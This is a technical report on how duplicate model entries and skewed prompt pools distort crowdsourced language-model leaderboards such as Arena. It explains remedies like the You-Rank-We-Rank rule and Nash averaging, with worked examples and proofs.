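If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of ranking first. A developer who enters two copies raises that chance to 2/11, or 18%. Five copies raise it to 5/14, or 36%, and ten to 10/19, or 53%, while each rival's chance drops to about 5%. More votes wouldn't remove this advantage, because no model is actually better than the others.

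### Simulations based on Arena's scores

Hays and colleagues tested how much copies help in more realistic conditions. They treated the scores that Arena published on 1 January 2026 for its largest leaderboards as the models' true strengths, and simulated votes from the Bradley-Terry model, giving each pair of models its leaderboard's average number of votes per pair. For each model in turn, they added between one and five copies, refitted the scores and recorded the highest rank that any copy reached.

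Entering copies of a model improved its best place on all six leaderboards. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy, and each further copy added slightly less than the one before. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and multi-turn conversations, where each pair of models had about 30 votes or fewer. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair.

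The models that gained the most had many rivals with almost the same score, so a few lucky points moved them past several others. The very best and very worst models gained little, partly because scores are further apart at the ends of the list. The best models also have little room to rise, since one that never finishes below third can gain at most two places. Copies can still do harm at the top, because moving from second to first is probably worth more to a company than moving from 90th to 82nd.

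The simulations assume that each new copy brings a full set of additional votes. A real site has a limited number of voters, so every copy takes votes away from other comparisons and makes all the scores noisier. The simulations also ignore Arena's uneven sampling of models.

### The You-Rank-We-Rank rule

Finding and removing copies is hard in practice because a site usually can't inspect a company's model, and a developer can change a copy slightly so that it no longer looks identical. Hays and colleagues propose a four-step rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that works without identifying copies.

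1. Each developer submits its models together with a list that ranks them from best to worst.

2. The site collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores in the usual way.

3. The site goes down each developer's list and lowers any score that is higher than the score of a model further up. Each model's final score is therefore the lowest fitted score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it.

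4. The site ranks all the models by final score. If two models from the same developer are tied, they keep the order of the developer's list.

Suppose a developer ranks its models X, Y and Z, in that order, and their fitted scores are 1500, 1512 and 1490. X and Z keep their scores, and the site lowers Y's to 1500. If X had scored 1480, all three would have ended with 1480.

To see the effect on copies, suppose a model's true score is 1500. Its developer enters it twice and has to put one copy first on its list. For simplicity, suppose also that one copy scores 1506 by luck and the other scores 1494, with each copy equally likely to get the higher score.

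| | first on list | second on list | best score now | best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first copy is lucky | 1506 | 1494 | 1506 | 1506 |
| second copy is lucky | 1494 | 1506 | 1506 | 1494 |
| average | 1500 | 1500 | 1506 | 1500 |

Under the present system, the developer always ends up with a score of 1506. Under the new rule, its best score is always that of the copy it put first, which averages 1500, the same as a single entry would get. Extra copies don't help, however many there are, because the developer must choose which one to put first before seeing the votes.

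Using the lowest score matters because averaging would leave half the advantage of copying. The idea of asking people to rank their own entries comes from peer review. The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a method in which authors rank their own papers, and when reviewers' scores contradict an author's ranking, the method in effect averages those scores. Applied to the table, averaging would give both copies 1500 whenever the second was lucky, and the developer's best score would average 1503.

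### How strong the guarantee is

Hays and colleagues prove that under You-Rank-We-Rank a developer can gain almost nothing by entering anything other than one copy of each model. For any small ε, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, any other choice raises the developer's expected payoff by at most ε, whatever the other developers enter and whatever rankings anyone submits. The guarantee is approximate because the rule cancels only the extra chance of a high score that copies provide. A copy also changes the opponents that other models face, which can move scores a little.

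In the simulations, the average gain from copies was close to zero on all six leaderboards, even with five copies. A few models in crowded parts of the ranking still gained up to about two places. The simulated developers always ranked their own models correctly.

The rule can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers' lists contain information that the votes lack. If the lists are correct, the largest error in any final score is never greater than the largest error in the original fit. Hays and colleagues counted how many pairs of models each method put in the wrong order. With correct lists, You-Rank-We-Rank made fewer mistakes on every leaderboard, often by many tens of pairs, and its lead grew as copies were added. With errors in the lists, it usually still did better, and it lost its advantage only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the lists was about as large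 as the number of models.

The rule doesn't make every score more accurate. Because it can only lower scores, it tends to underrate models in the lower part of a developer's list. If a developer has two different models of equal strength, each with a standard error of 6 points, the one it lists second will score about 3 points too low on average. A developer with only one model avoids this bias.

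The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. In the earlier example, where X beats every other agent 70% of the time, adding a second copy of Z, the weakest agent, put Y ahead of X. A developer that owns both Y and Z can therefore enter Z twice to rank Y first. The site doesn't lower Y's score, because no model ranks above Y. Preventing this requires a different way of calculating the ratings, such as Nash averaging.

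### When developers have a reason to misreport

A developer may do better by submitting a list that it knows to be wrong. Hays and colleagues give the example of a company with a closed model, A, and a slightly weaker open-weight model, B. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but B has a good chance on the open-weight one. If the company truthfully puts A first and A has bad luck with the votes, the site lowers B's score to match A's, which may cost B the top place on the open-weight leaderboard. The company avoids this risk by putting B first. A's score may then be too low, but A could not have won either leaderboard anyway.

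With enough votes, the gain from such a lie becomes negligible, because A is then very unlikely to score below B. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that this helps little, since a site with that many votes has less need of the rule. Under the basic rule, a list that wrongly places B above A also prevents A from ever ranking higher than B, no matter how many votes show that A is better.

One of the two suggested variants, the uncertainty-aware version, lowers a score only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Once the votes clearly separate two models, the developer's list no longer matters, so the ranking eventually becomes correct even if the lists are wrong. But the guarantee against copies is slightly weaker, by α, the probability that at least one of the intervals misses the true score.

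This version may need very many votes before it overrules a developer. To keep α at 5% across all pairs of 300 models, the intervals have to be about two and a half times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. A model's current margin of 8 points would grow to about 20. Two such models would have to be 40 points apart for their intervals to separate, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena.

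The other variant, local You-Rank-We-Rank, applies the rule separately on each leaderboard. Only models from the same developer that are eligible for that leaderboard can then lower a model's score. In the example, A can't lower B's score on the open-weight leaderboard because A isn't on it. The developer's best final score on any leaderboard is the fitted score of the eligible model it ranked highest, so the developer does best to rank its strongest model first. Hays and colleagues prove that truthful ranking is optimal here with any number of votes, as long as the developer enters each model once. However, the site has to define every leaderboard in advance, and two models may appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse readers.

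Developers may also get their lists wrong because they don't know which of their models voters will prefer. Private testing would help, because a company with five models has only ten pairs to compare and can learn their order from far fewer votes than a full leaderboard needs. If the site leaves those votes out of the public ranking, the company can't benefit from lucky test results. Private testing, which Singh and colleagues criticise, would then make the public ranking more accurate.

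### Copies that arrive one at a time

All these results assume that developers submit their models and lists before any votes come in. On a real leaderboard, models arrive continually, and a developer would need to update its list whenever it released a new one. Duplicates could then give the developer an advantage again. It could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter another copy at the top of the list if the first was unlucky. The site wouldn't lower the new copy's score, because no model is above it on the list. The developer could repeat this until one copy did well.

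Hays and colleagues describe this attack and leave a solution to future work. Requiring new models to enter at the bottom of the list would stop it, but then no new model could score higher than its developer's older ones. Limiting how often a developer may add models would at least give it fewer chances to attack, though it would also delay some genuine releases.

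## Skewed prompt pools and when repetition should count

You-Rank-We-Rank protects a leaderboard against extra copies of models, but prompts can repeat too. If half the prompts on a site are about code, half of every model's record comes from coding, so developers who want a better score have a reason to focus on it.

### Why an average favours the most common skill

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe this incentive with some simple algebra. A prompt is a list p of shares that add up to 1, one for each skill it tests, so a request to document a function might be 70% coding and 30% writing. A model is a list m of its ability levels in the same skills. On prompt p, model i's advantage over model j is

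p · (m_i − m_j)

which means the gap in each skill, multiplied by that skill's share of the prompt and added up. Over all prompts and opponents, model i's average advantage is

p̄ · (m_i − m̄)

where p̄ is the average prompt and m̄ is the average model. Each skill counts in proportion to its share of p̄, so p̄ is also the direction in which a model's rating rises fastest.

Suppose a pool has 100 prompts that each test one skill: 50 coding, 30 writing and 20 maths. A developer has one unit of improvement to divide among the skills. Dividing it equally raises the model's average advantage by 0.33, dividing it in proportion to p̄ raises it by 0.38, and putting it all into coding raises it by 0.5. (The direction of p̄ is best for a step of fixed length, but here the total is fixed, so it is best to improve only the most common skill.) If somebody then submits one of the maths prompts another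 40 times, maths makes up 43% of the pool and coding only 36%. The developer should now switch to maths, although nobody's needs have changed.

### A simulation of developers chasing ratings

Liu and colleagues simulated what happens when developers build every new model to get the top rating. They used a synthetic test because nobody can rerun the development of real language models or separate a leaderboard's influence from developers' other motives.

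Each of the 32 trials began with random models and prompts. At every step, a new model built from random bundles of improvements and selected to get the highest possible rating entered. In one version of the simulation, the prompts stayed the same. In the other, a new prompt, the best of 64 candidates, also entered at every step.

They compared Elo with a method that rates models and prompts at an equilibrium of a game between them. Under Elo, the best prompt was the one with the highest separability, meaning the average size of the gap it reveals between two models. The benchmark Arena-Hard used a similar criterion to select its prompts. Under the equilibrium method, neither models nor prompts were rated by a plain average.

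The measure of diversity was Shannon entropy, which is highest when all skills have equal shares and zero when one skill has the whole share. With four skills, equal shares give 2 bits, while a split of 70% for one skill and 10% for each of the others gives 1.36 bits.

Under Elo, the models' skill entropy fell steadily even when the prompts never changed, because new models kept improving at whatever the initial prompts happened to test most. Adding prompts made the decline worse and narrowed the range of skills the prompts tested, because the prompts that separate models best test the skill in which the models differ most, and each one increases that skill's share of p̄. Under the equilibrium ratings, entropy stayed high, and successive models improved at different skills.

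Optimizing for an average score can therefore narrow a model's skills without any cheating, but how much it narrows real models is much less clear. The simulated skills are independent, so getting better at coding never helps with maths. The returns to improving a skill also never diminish in the simulation, whereas real voters can hardly tell two models apart once both answer nearly perfectly, which gives developers a reason to work on other skills. Real companies also have to please customers as well as do well on a leaderboard. Cohere's fine-tuning experiment with Arena data supports the simulated result, but it involved only one small model.

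Entropy also gives every skill equal weight. If half of all users really want help with code, a model that specialises in code may be what they need, and the fall in entropy does not hurt them.

### What people ask on Arena

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers battles from 17 April to 25 July 2025. The prompt shares are for the redesigned site, which launched in late May.

| category | share of prompts |
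|---|---|
| hard prompts | 37% |
| coding | 26% |
| instruction following | 21% |
| multi-turn | 18% |
| long query | 13% |
| creative writing | 12% |
| maths | 7% |

A prompt can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The prompts came in more than 100 languages, and slightly over half were in English.

Sorting the prompts by topic gives a similar result. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of user-defined leaderboards, reports that developer- and AI-related topics account for 30% of the site's prompts.

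*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) grouped 140,000 released conversations by the words in the first message, and the topics ranged from 589 to 37,478 votes, excluding ties. Grouping by words tends to leave one large miscellaneous cluster, so the biggest topic may not be a real one. The site's search leaderboard has a different mix. Its largest topics were technology comparisons at 22%, market analysis at 12% and entertainment characters at 11%, according to *Search Arena* (2025).

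The mix also changes over time, partly for reasons unrelated to what visitors want. LMArena found that by mid-2025 coding and hard prompts had become more common and creative writing less common. The share of prompts labelled as instruction following had also fallen, mainly because the site had switched to a stricter language model for labelling. The one-model chats that began to count in May 2026 shifted the mix again, towards what Arena describes as longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following.

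Small changes in the mix of prompts can reorder models that are close together. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores from 1 December 2025 on general prompts with those on expert prompts, the most demanding 5.5%. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460 on general prompts but trailed by 1440 to 1545 on expert prompts. If the overall gap were a simple average over prompts, which is roughly true for gaps this small, raising the share of expert prompts by four to five percentage points would eliminate Grok's lead.

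Repeated prompts are also common. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, and treated two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On a typical day, about a quarter of prompts matched one from an earlier day. The repeats were mostly greetings, stock questions for testing models (such as how many r's are in "strawberry"), and prompts that one person submitted several times in a day.

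Long sessions are another kind of repetition. On the redesigned site, a visitor can vote, continue the conversation with two new models and vote again. About 30% of votes in the 2025 data came after the first vote of a session, and one session reached 118 votes. LMArena counted only first votes when it calculated the category shares, so that long sessions wouldn't dominate, but the leaderboard counts all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Having to continue from another model's answer in later rounds could also explain these changes, since the Gemini models did better when that answer came from a Gemini model.

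### What Arena corrects

Arena limits how often the same prompt can count. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes the original rule, which kept at most 25 copies of each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts and removed 8.6% of the votes. In July 2025, Arena introduced a stricter version that limits the top 0.5% of prompts by frequency and removes about 10% of votes. Arena extended de-duplication to its text-to-image and video leaderboards in January 2026.

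The newer rule identifies repeats by a hash, a short code computed from the text, so a reworded prompt counts as new. More importantly, removing repeated texts does little about different prompts that test the same skill. In an invented pool of 10,000 prompts, for example, 900 are "hello", 100 are the strawberry question and the rest are all different.

| | count every prompt | at most 25 copies | count each text once |
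|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 9% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| strawberry question | 1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 2,700 different software prompts | 27% | 29.8% | 30% |
| 6,300 other prompts | 63% | 69.6% | 70% |

De-duplication nearly eliminates the greetings but slightly increases the weight of software prompts. Exact clone invariance wouldn't fully solve this either, because most software prompts give somewhat different results and so aren't exact clones.

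Separate leaderboards let readers choose a pool closer to their own needs, but they don't change the mix of prompts behind the overall ranking. The Hard Prompts board includes prompts that a language model judged to meet at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity and domain knowledge. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts in general but dropped well down the ranking on the hard ones. In November 2025 the site added the Expert board and eight boards for occupational fields, including law, medicine and mathematics.

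Two other corrections, style control and reweighting, do not make the prompts represent anyone's needs. The style control that LMSYS introduced corrects for the style of answers, and the scores for Grok and Claude above already include it. Reweighting, according to Arena, keeps scores unbiased however the site samples its models.

### The case for and against counting repeats

Marris and colleagues argue that a task that appears ten times shouldn't count ten times. Evaluators often don't discover that tasks overlap until they have used them, so someone has to keep pruning the pool, which becomes impractical as it grows. With a clone-invariant method, evaluators can include all their data without pruning, and a developer gains nothing by flooding Arena with copies of a favourable prompt. Marris and colleagues also point out that Arena's visitors may not represent all users, which weakens the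 case for weighting prompts by how often those visitors submit them.

Lanctot and colleagues object that evaluators cannot make an important task count for more if the method ignores copied tasks. They therefore exclude such methods from their own framework, in which tasks vote on agents and the evaluator decides how much each task counts.

Their objection is strongest when the pool is a fair sample of the work a model will do. For example, a company might test two models on 100 customer requests, of which 80 are password resets and 20 are billing disputes.

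| | password resets | billing disputes | average over requests | average over the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 77.5% |
| model B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 82.5% |

Model A would solve more of the company's requests, and a score that counts each kind once would not show this. But frequency doesn't measure how bad a failure is. If failing a billing dispute is three times as bad as failing a password reset, the weighted averages are 80% for A and 83% for B, and B is the better choice. The company needs weights that reflect both how often a request occurs and how much it matters, while a plain average uses only the frequency and a clone-invariant method uses neither.

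A supporter of clone invariance can reply that explicit weights work only if the evaluator knows what each task measures. An evaluator could easily have missed the near-copy of task 3 in the opening example, which is a good reason to distrust equal weights. It's a weaker reason to prefer an equilibrium's weights, since they come from the pattern of results and may not match anyone's priorities either.

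Evaluators who use an invariant method still decide which tasks to include. They can also combine the two approaches by dividing the tasks into topics, rating the models within each topic by a clone-invariant method, and averaging the topic ratings with published weights. Copying a prompt then doesn't change the ratings if the copy is assigned to the same topic, and important topics can still count for more. However, someone has to draw the boundaries between topics, and those boundaries can change. When LMArena replaced the model that labelled instruction-following prompts, 89% of the new model's labels were correct on a small test set, up from 57% for the old one, but it missed more of the prompts that belonged in the category.

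Readers could also set the weights themselves. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) presents a leaderboard built on 522 real queries. Users select the topics and the criteria for a good answer, and the system recalculates each model's win rate against a baseline. This suits someone choosing a model for a known purpose, but it doesn't produce a single public ranking, and a reward model judges the answers instead of human voters.

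### Telling real demand from accidental repetition

Repeated prompts are evidence of demand if people would ask them even without a leaderboard to vote on. Nobody can observe this directly, but an evaluator with access to the logs can estimate it.

Counting people instead of prompts is a good start, because fifty people who each ask a question once probably want an answer, while one person who asks it fifty times is probably testing models. Arena welcomes repeats by the same person, because that person then judges many pairs of models by the same standards. An evaluator can keep all fifty votes for this reason and give each a fiftieth of the weight. The same weighting works for long sessions.

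Timing also helps distinguish repeated prompts that reflect everyday needs from those written to test a new model. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of fresh prompts on the site fell sharply, and many of the most common prompts were versions of the strawberry question. Everyday needs, such as help with a spreadsheet, don't depend on when a model is released.

A prompt pool is best compared with ordinary use. Arena can compare its battles with its one-model chats, where visitors presumably come more often to get an answer than to compare models. A prompt that is common in battles but rare in those chats is probably a test question. Finding similar prompt frequencies in both would be less informative, because both reflect the kind of people who visit Arena. A company choosing a model for its own staff or customers should use its own logs.

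Some prompts reflect real demand for something the leaderboard can't measure. In August 2025, a Google image model nicknamed "nano-banana" brought a wave of visitors to Arena. Some asked for pictures on the vision leaderboard, where the models could only reply in text. Arena filtered those prompts out because votes on them were weak evidence of how well the models understood images.

Before settling a doubtful case, it's worth refitting the ratings three ways, counting every repeat of a prompt, counting the prompt once per person, and counting it once overall. If the models stay in the same order, the choice of rule makes no practical difference. If the leader changes, the evaluator can calculate the share of the pool at which this happens, as with the expert prompts for Grok and Claude, and publish it with the ranking. Readers can then judge whether their own use falls above or below that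 share.

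## Computing a Nash average, step by step

Nash averaging, a method from Balduzzi and colleagues, calculates weights from the table of results, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide by hand how much a repeated prompt should count. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists it among the ways to rate agents across many tasks, citing its invariance to clones.

### Agents against agents

The calculation starts from a complete table of win rates.

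1. Convert every win rate to log-odds, A_ij = log(p_ij / p_ji). The entry is positive if agent i usually beats agent j, and A_ji is always −A_ij. An agent's entry against itself is zero.

2. Treat A as the payoffs of a game. Two imaginary players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents, and the first player receives the log-odds of its choice beating the other's. Both players have the same options, so the game is worth zero to each of them. Find weights p that no agent beats on average:

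   p_i ≥ 0 for every i

   p_1 + … + p_n = 1

   A_i1 p_1 + … + A_in p_n ≤ 0 for every i

3. If several sets of weights meet these conditions, choose the one with the highest entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i. This is the most even set.

4. Rate each agent by its expected log-odds against an opponent drawn with those weights. In matrix notation, the ratings are Ap.

The last condition in step 2 means that no rating is positive. The average of the ratings, weighted by p, is zero because each A_ij cancels A_ji. Since no rating is above zero, the average can be zero only if every agent with positive weight is rated exactly zero. These agents therefore tie for first place, and the other ratings show how far each agent falls short of them.

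In the appendix to the original paper, Balduzzi and colleagues reverse the sign of the condition, requiring every entry of Ap to be at least zero instead of at most zero. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, gives the correct sign, and the numerical examples in the original paper also use it. If one agent loses to all the others, code that uses the reversed condition puts all the weight on that agent, and the ratings then measure how well everyone does against the weakest opponent.

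### A cycle with a copy

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the method with three agents in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. Equal weights satisfy the conditions. A's expected result is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/3 = 0, and the same holds for B and C, so all three agents get a rating of 0.

Now a second copy of C enters. The two copies have log-odds of 0 against each other.

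| | log-odds against A | against B | against C₁ | against C₂ | plain average | weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C₁ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C₂ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

The plain average now puts B first, 2.3 (400 Elo points) ahead of A. Under Nash averaging, the two copies of C split its weight of 1/3 evenly, so each gets 1/6 and A's result is still 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0. Any other division between the copies, such as 1/3 and 0, would also satisfy the conditions, but Nash averaging uses the even split because it has the highest entropy.

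### Win rates of 100%

Log-odds are infinite when one agent always beats another, as the policy-network version of AlphaGo did against Zen in the Go example described earlier. An evaluator can replace the 100% win rate with a slightly lower one, but then has to choose how much lower.

Another option is to change the payoff. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, study ratings that vary with the prompt or the user group, and they set the payoff to the probability that i beats j minus the probability that j beats i. A certain win is then worth 1 and an even match 0. (Voting theorists call the equilibrium of this version a maximal lottery.)

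The Nash average for three agents in a cycle is easy to compute by hand, because each agent's weight is proportional to the payoff in the match between the other two. The three Go programs get the following weights.

| | log-odds, 100% replaced by 99% | log-odds, 100% replaced by 99.9% | difference in win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network | 79% | 85% | 62.5% |
| AlphaGo with policy network | 7% | 5% | 12.5% |
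| Zen | 14% | 10% | 25% |

The three programs tie at zero whichever payoff is used. But the rating of a fourth program with zero weight would depend on the payoff, because that rating would be an average of the program's results against these three. The choice of payoff doesn't affect clone invariance, which requires only that A_ji = −A_ij.

Missing pairs are a more serious obstacle. Many models on a leaderboard may never have been compared directly, so those entries have to be estimated. If a Bradley-Terry fit supplies them, the estimates themselves contain no cycles, and they inherit any distortion that duplicates caused in the fit. Ma and colleagues prove a bound for their version of the game in which errors in the estimated payoffs carry over directly to the weights, and much of their paper is about reducing those errors.

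### Agents against tasks

For benchmark scores, let S_ij be agent i's score on task j, with higher scores better. One player now picks agents and tries to get a high score, while the other picks tasks and tries to keep the score low. The task player's weights y solve a linear program:

minimise v, subject to

S_i1 y_1 + … + S_in y_n ≤ v for every agent i

y_j ≥ 0 for every j, and y_1 + … + y_n = 1

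Here v is the highest score that any agent gets on the weighted tasks, and the program makes it as low as possible. The agent player's weights x solve the mirror image:

maximise w, subject to

x_1 S_1j + … + x_m S_mj ≥ w for every task j

x_i ≥ 0 for every i, and x_1 + … + x_m = 1

These programs are duals of each other, so the lowest possible v equals the highest possible w, and we call this shared value v*. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains this duality for zero-sum games in general. The second step fixes v at v* and finds the y with the highest entropy that satisfies the constraints, then does the same for x with w fixed at v*.

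An agent's rating is its average score across the tasks, weighted by y. A task's difficulty is the agents' average score on it, weighted by x and negated so that harder tasks rank higher.

Balduzzi and colleagues use a more complicated, symmetric game in which each player chooses both a mixture of agents and a mixture of tasks. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the simpler game gives the same answer, and that the entropy of the combined choice is the sum of the entropies of the two mixtures, so each can be maximised separately. In their notation the agent player minimises, so the sign of S must be switched if higher scores are better.

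### The three-task table again

In the table that opened the report, a near-copy of task 3 reversed the order of agents A, B and C. To find the Nash average of the original three tasks by hand, suppose that only tasks 1 and 3 get weight and that the weights make A and C score the same:

89y + 76(1 − y) = 79y + 99(1 − y)

This gives y = 23/33 for task 1 and 10/33 for task 3. A and C then both score 2807/33, or about 85.06, and B scores 85. These task weights are optimal if some mixture of agents scores at least 2807/33 on every task. A mixture with weights of 20/33 on A and 13/33 on C does this, as the bottom row shows.

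| | task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | near-copy of task 3 | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| task weight | 23/33 | 0 | 10/33 | 0 | |
| agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 85.06 |
| agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.00 |
| agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 85.06 |
| mixture of A and C | 85.06 | 85.52 | 85.06 | 85.27 | |

This mixture scores at least 85.06 whatever the task weights, so at least one of A and C does too. The task player therefore cannot do better than the weights in the table. No other weights do as well, because any weight on task 2 or the near-copy would raise the mixture's score above 85.06.

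The near-copy gets no weight and changes no agent's rating, but this is not guaranteed for near-copies. If the mixture had scored below 85.06 on the new task, the task player would have used that task, and small changes of this kind can make the ratings jump.

An exact copy of task 3 would have been harmless, because the two versions would have split the task's weight and received 5/33 each. Copying agent A is harmless too. Under plain averages, a second A made task 1 look easier, but under Nash averaging the two copies get 10/33 each and the difficulty of every task stays the same.

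B comes last because it scores 85 on both of the tasks that have weight, just below what a mixture of A and C can guarantee. A reader might reasonably prefer B, which never scores below 84. The method does not reward consistency in a single agent, because the agent player can mix agents.

Scores on different tasks must also be on comparable scales. Balduzzi and colleagues used a set of Atari games with very different point systems, so they subtracted the lowest score on each game and then divided by the maximum, which made every game run from 0 to 1. The choice of how to adjust scores can change the result. If every agent scored 10 points more on task 1, the gaps between the plain averages would stay the same, but task 1 would no longer be hard enough to be worth choosing. The weights would become 23/42 on task 2 and 19/42 on task 3, and A and C would tie at 85.31.

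### Choosing between equilibria

A zero-sum game can have more than one equilibrium, but any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues use this to prove that the entropy rule always gives a single equilibrium. If two different equilibria both had the highest entropy, their average would be an equilibrium with even higher entropy.

The entropy step is easy to overlook because the first step already returns a valid equilibrium. In their own Atari analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues used the equilibrium that a linear-programming solver gave them, though they said it should be possible to find the one with maximum entropy.

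Different algorithms can return different equilibria of the same game. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several standard methods on six small games with exactly known equilibria. In one game, which contained a duplicated option, the maximum-entropy equilibrium had a coordinate of 0.25. Regularized Nash dynamics and CFR+, which is widely used for poker, both returned 0.25, but fictitious play returned 0.504. On less symmetric games, CFR+ also missed the maximum-entropy equilibrium. On 180 random games built to have many equilibria, regularized Nash dynamics reached maximum entropy every time it converged, while CFR+ fell short of it in 94% of the games that both methods solved. This is one author's preprint on very small games, but it implies that two correct programs may compute different leaderboard ratings from the same table unless the code explicitly maximises entropy.

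Maximising entropy subject to linear constraints is a standard convex problem. An evaluator who only has a linear-programming solver can approximate the entropy curve with short straight segments. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves an error bound for this approach. With 100 agents and an allowed error of 0.01, the bound requires about 3,700 segments per agent, or 368,000 extra constraints in total, so a convex solver is probably easier to use. OpenSpiel, an open-source collection of games and game-solving methods, lists an implementation of Nash averaging in its *Available algorithms* index.

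Ma and colleagues avoid choosing between equilibria by altering the game. They subtract a penalty from each player's payoff, for instance one that grows as the player's weights become more concentrated, and the altered game has exactly one equilibrium. They use this equilibrium to identify a set of winning agents, not to rate agents by their results against it. Such ratings would not be clone-invariant, because the penalty isn't. Take rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1 and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. All three options rate zero. Adding a second rock moves rock to −0.011, paper to +0.006 and scissors to +0.005, since dividing weight between two rocks reduces the penalty. The shift is far smaller than under plain averages, where paper would gain 0.25.

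### Why copies don't change the ratings

Suppose p is an equilibrium of a table of agents, and we add an exact copy of agent k. For the argument, we need only assume that the copy's column is identical to k's.

Divide k's weight between the original and the copy in any proportion, say αp_k and (1 − α)p_k, and leave all the other weights alone. For any agent i, the part of its rating that comes from these two opponents is

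A_ik αp_k + A_ik (1 − α)p_k = A_ik p_k

which is what k alone contributed before. So agent i's rating doesn't change. The copy has the same results as k, and so it has the same rating as k. Since no rating was positive before, none is positive now, and the divided weights are an equilibrium of the larger table.

Conversely, if we start from any equilibrium of the larger table and add the two copies' weights together, we get an equilibrium of the original table with the same ratings. The proof uses the same sum. Adding a copy therefore leaves the set of possible ratings unchanged.

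If the original table has only one equilibrium, the proof is complete. Every equilibrium of the larger table is then a division of that one, and they all give the same ratings. The entropy rule merely settles the division. Splitting k's weight in the proportion α raises the entropy by

p_k × [−α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)]

which is largest at α = 1/2, so the copies get equal weights.

For agents and tasks the reasoning is the same, with one player's weights divided and the other's left alone.

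### An exception when there are ties

Balduzzi and colleagues state the result for every table, but in their proof they don't check which equilibrium the entropy rule selects after a copy is added. If the original table has several equilibria with different ratings, adding a copy may change which one the rule selects.

Suppose D and E each beat the other half the time, D beats F with log-odds of 1, and E beats F with log-odds of 2. Any division of the weight between D and E is an equilibrium, so F's rating can be anything from −1 to −2. Maximum entropy gives D and E half each, which puts F at −1.5. If a second copy of E is added, D and the two copies of E get a third each, and F falls to −1.67. With ten copies of E, F would be at −1.91.

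Adding the copy can also change the order of the agents. Suppose a new agent, G, loses to D by 2 and to E by 1.2. Adding the copy raises G's score from −1.6 to −1.47, which moves it from behind F to ahead of F.

A remark by Leal helps to explain this. Maximising entropy means choosing the equilibrium closest, in relative entropy, to equal weights for all the options. Adding a copy distorts equal weighting, so when the results allow more than one equilibrium, using entropy to choose between them brings back part of that distortion.

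How often a game has more than one equilibrium depends on the data. Brandl shows that a game between agents has exactly one equilibrium with probability 1 if its payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution. Brandl also cites a proof that a table recording only which agent wins each pair, with no draws, always has exactly one. Exact ties are more likely when each pair has few votes. Even if there are several equilibria, an agent that has weight in any of them stays in first place, because it rates zero in all of them.

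The evaluator can restore exact invariance by merging agents with identical rows before solving, so that the solver gets the same table however many copies there are. Alternatively, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest ratings each agent gets across all equilibria. This requires two more linear programs per agent, and copies can't change the range because they don't change the set of possible ratings.

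Copying is a little less of a problem with benchmark data, because agents' ratings depend only on the task weights, and copying an agent only repeats a constraint in the optimization problem that determines those weights. Copying an agent therefore never changes the other agents' ratings, even when there are many equilibria. Copying a task still can if more than one set of task weights is optimal.

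The problem is worse in other kinds of games. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. It isn't zero-sum, since a crash is bad for both. Their version has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which each driver swerves with probability 11/12. The third has the highest entropy. Once the option of going straight has a duplicate, a driver who always goes straight can choose between the two versions at random, which adds entropy without changing the outcome. The total entropy of an equilibrium in which only one driver swerves then rises from 0 to 0.693, just above the 0.689 of the equilibrium in which both usually swerve. The rule therefore selects a different equilibrium, with different ratings. Marris and colleagues accordingly describe Nash averaging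 as a method for two-player zero-sum games only.

### What the method returns in simple cases

If the results are purely transitive, meaning the log-odds for each pair of agents is the difference between their scores, all the weight goes to the agent with the highest score, or is split equally among agents tied for it. Each agent's rating is then its score minus the highest score. Nash averaging therefore gives the same ranking as Bradley-Terry, with the same gaps between agents. Multiplying the ratings by 174 converts them to Elo points relative to the leader.

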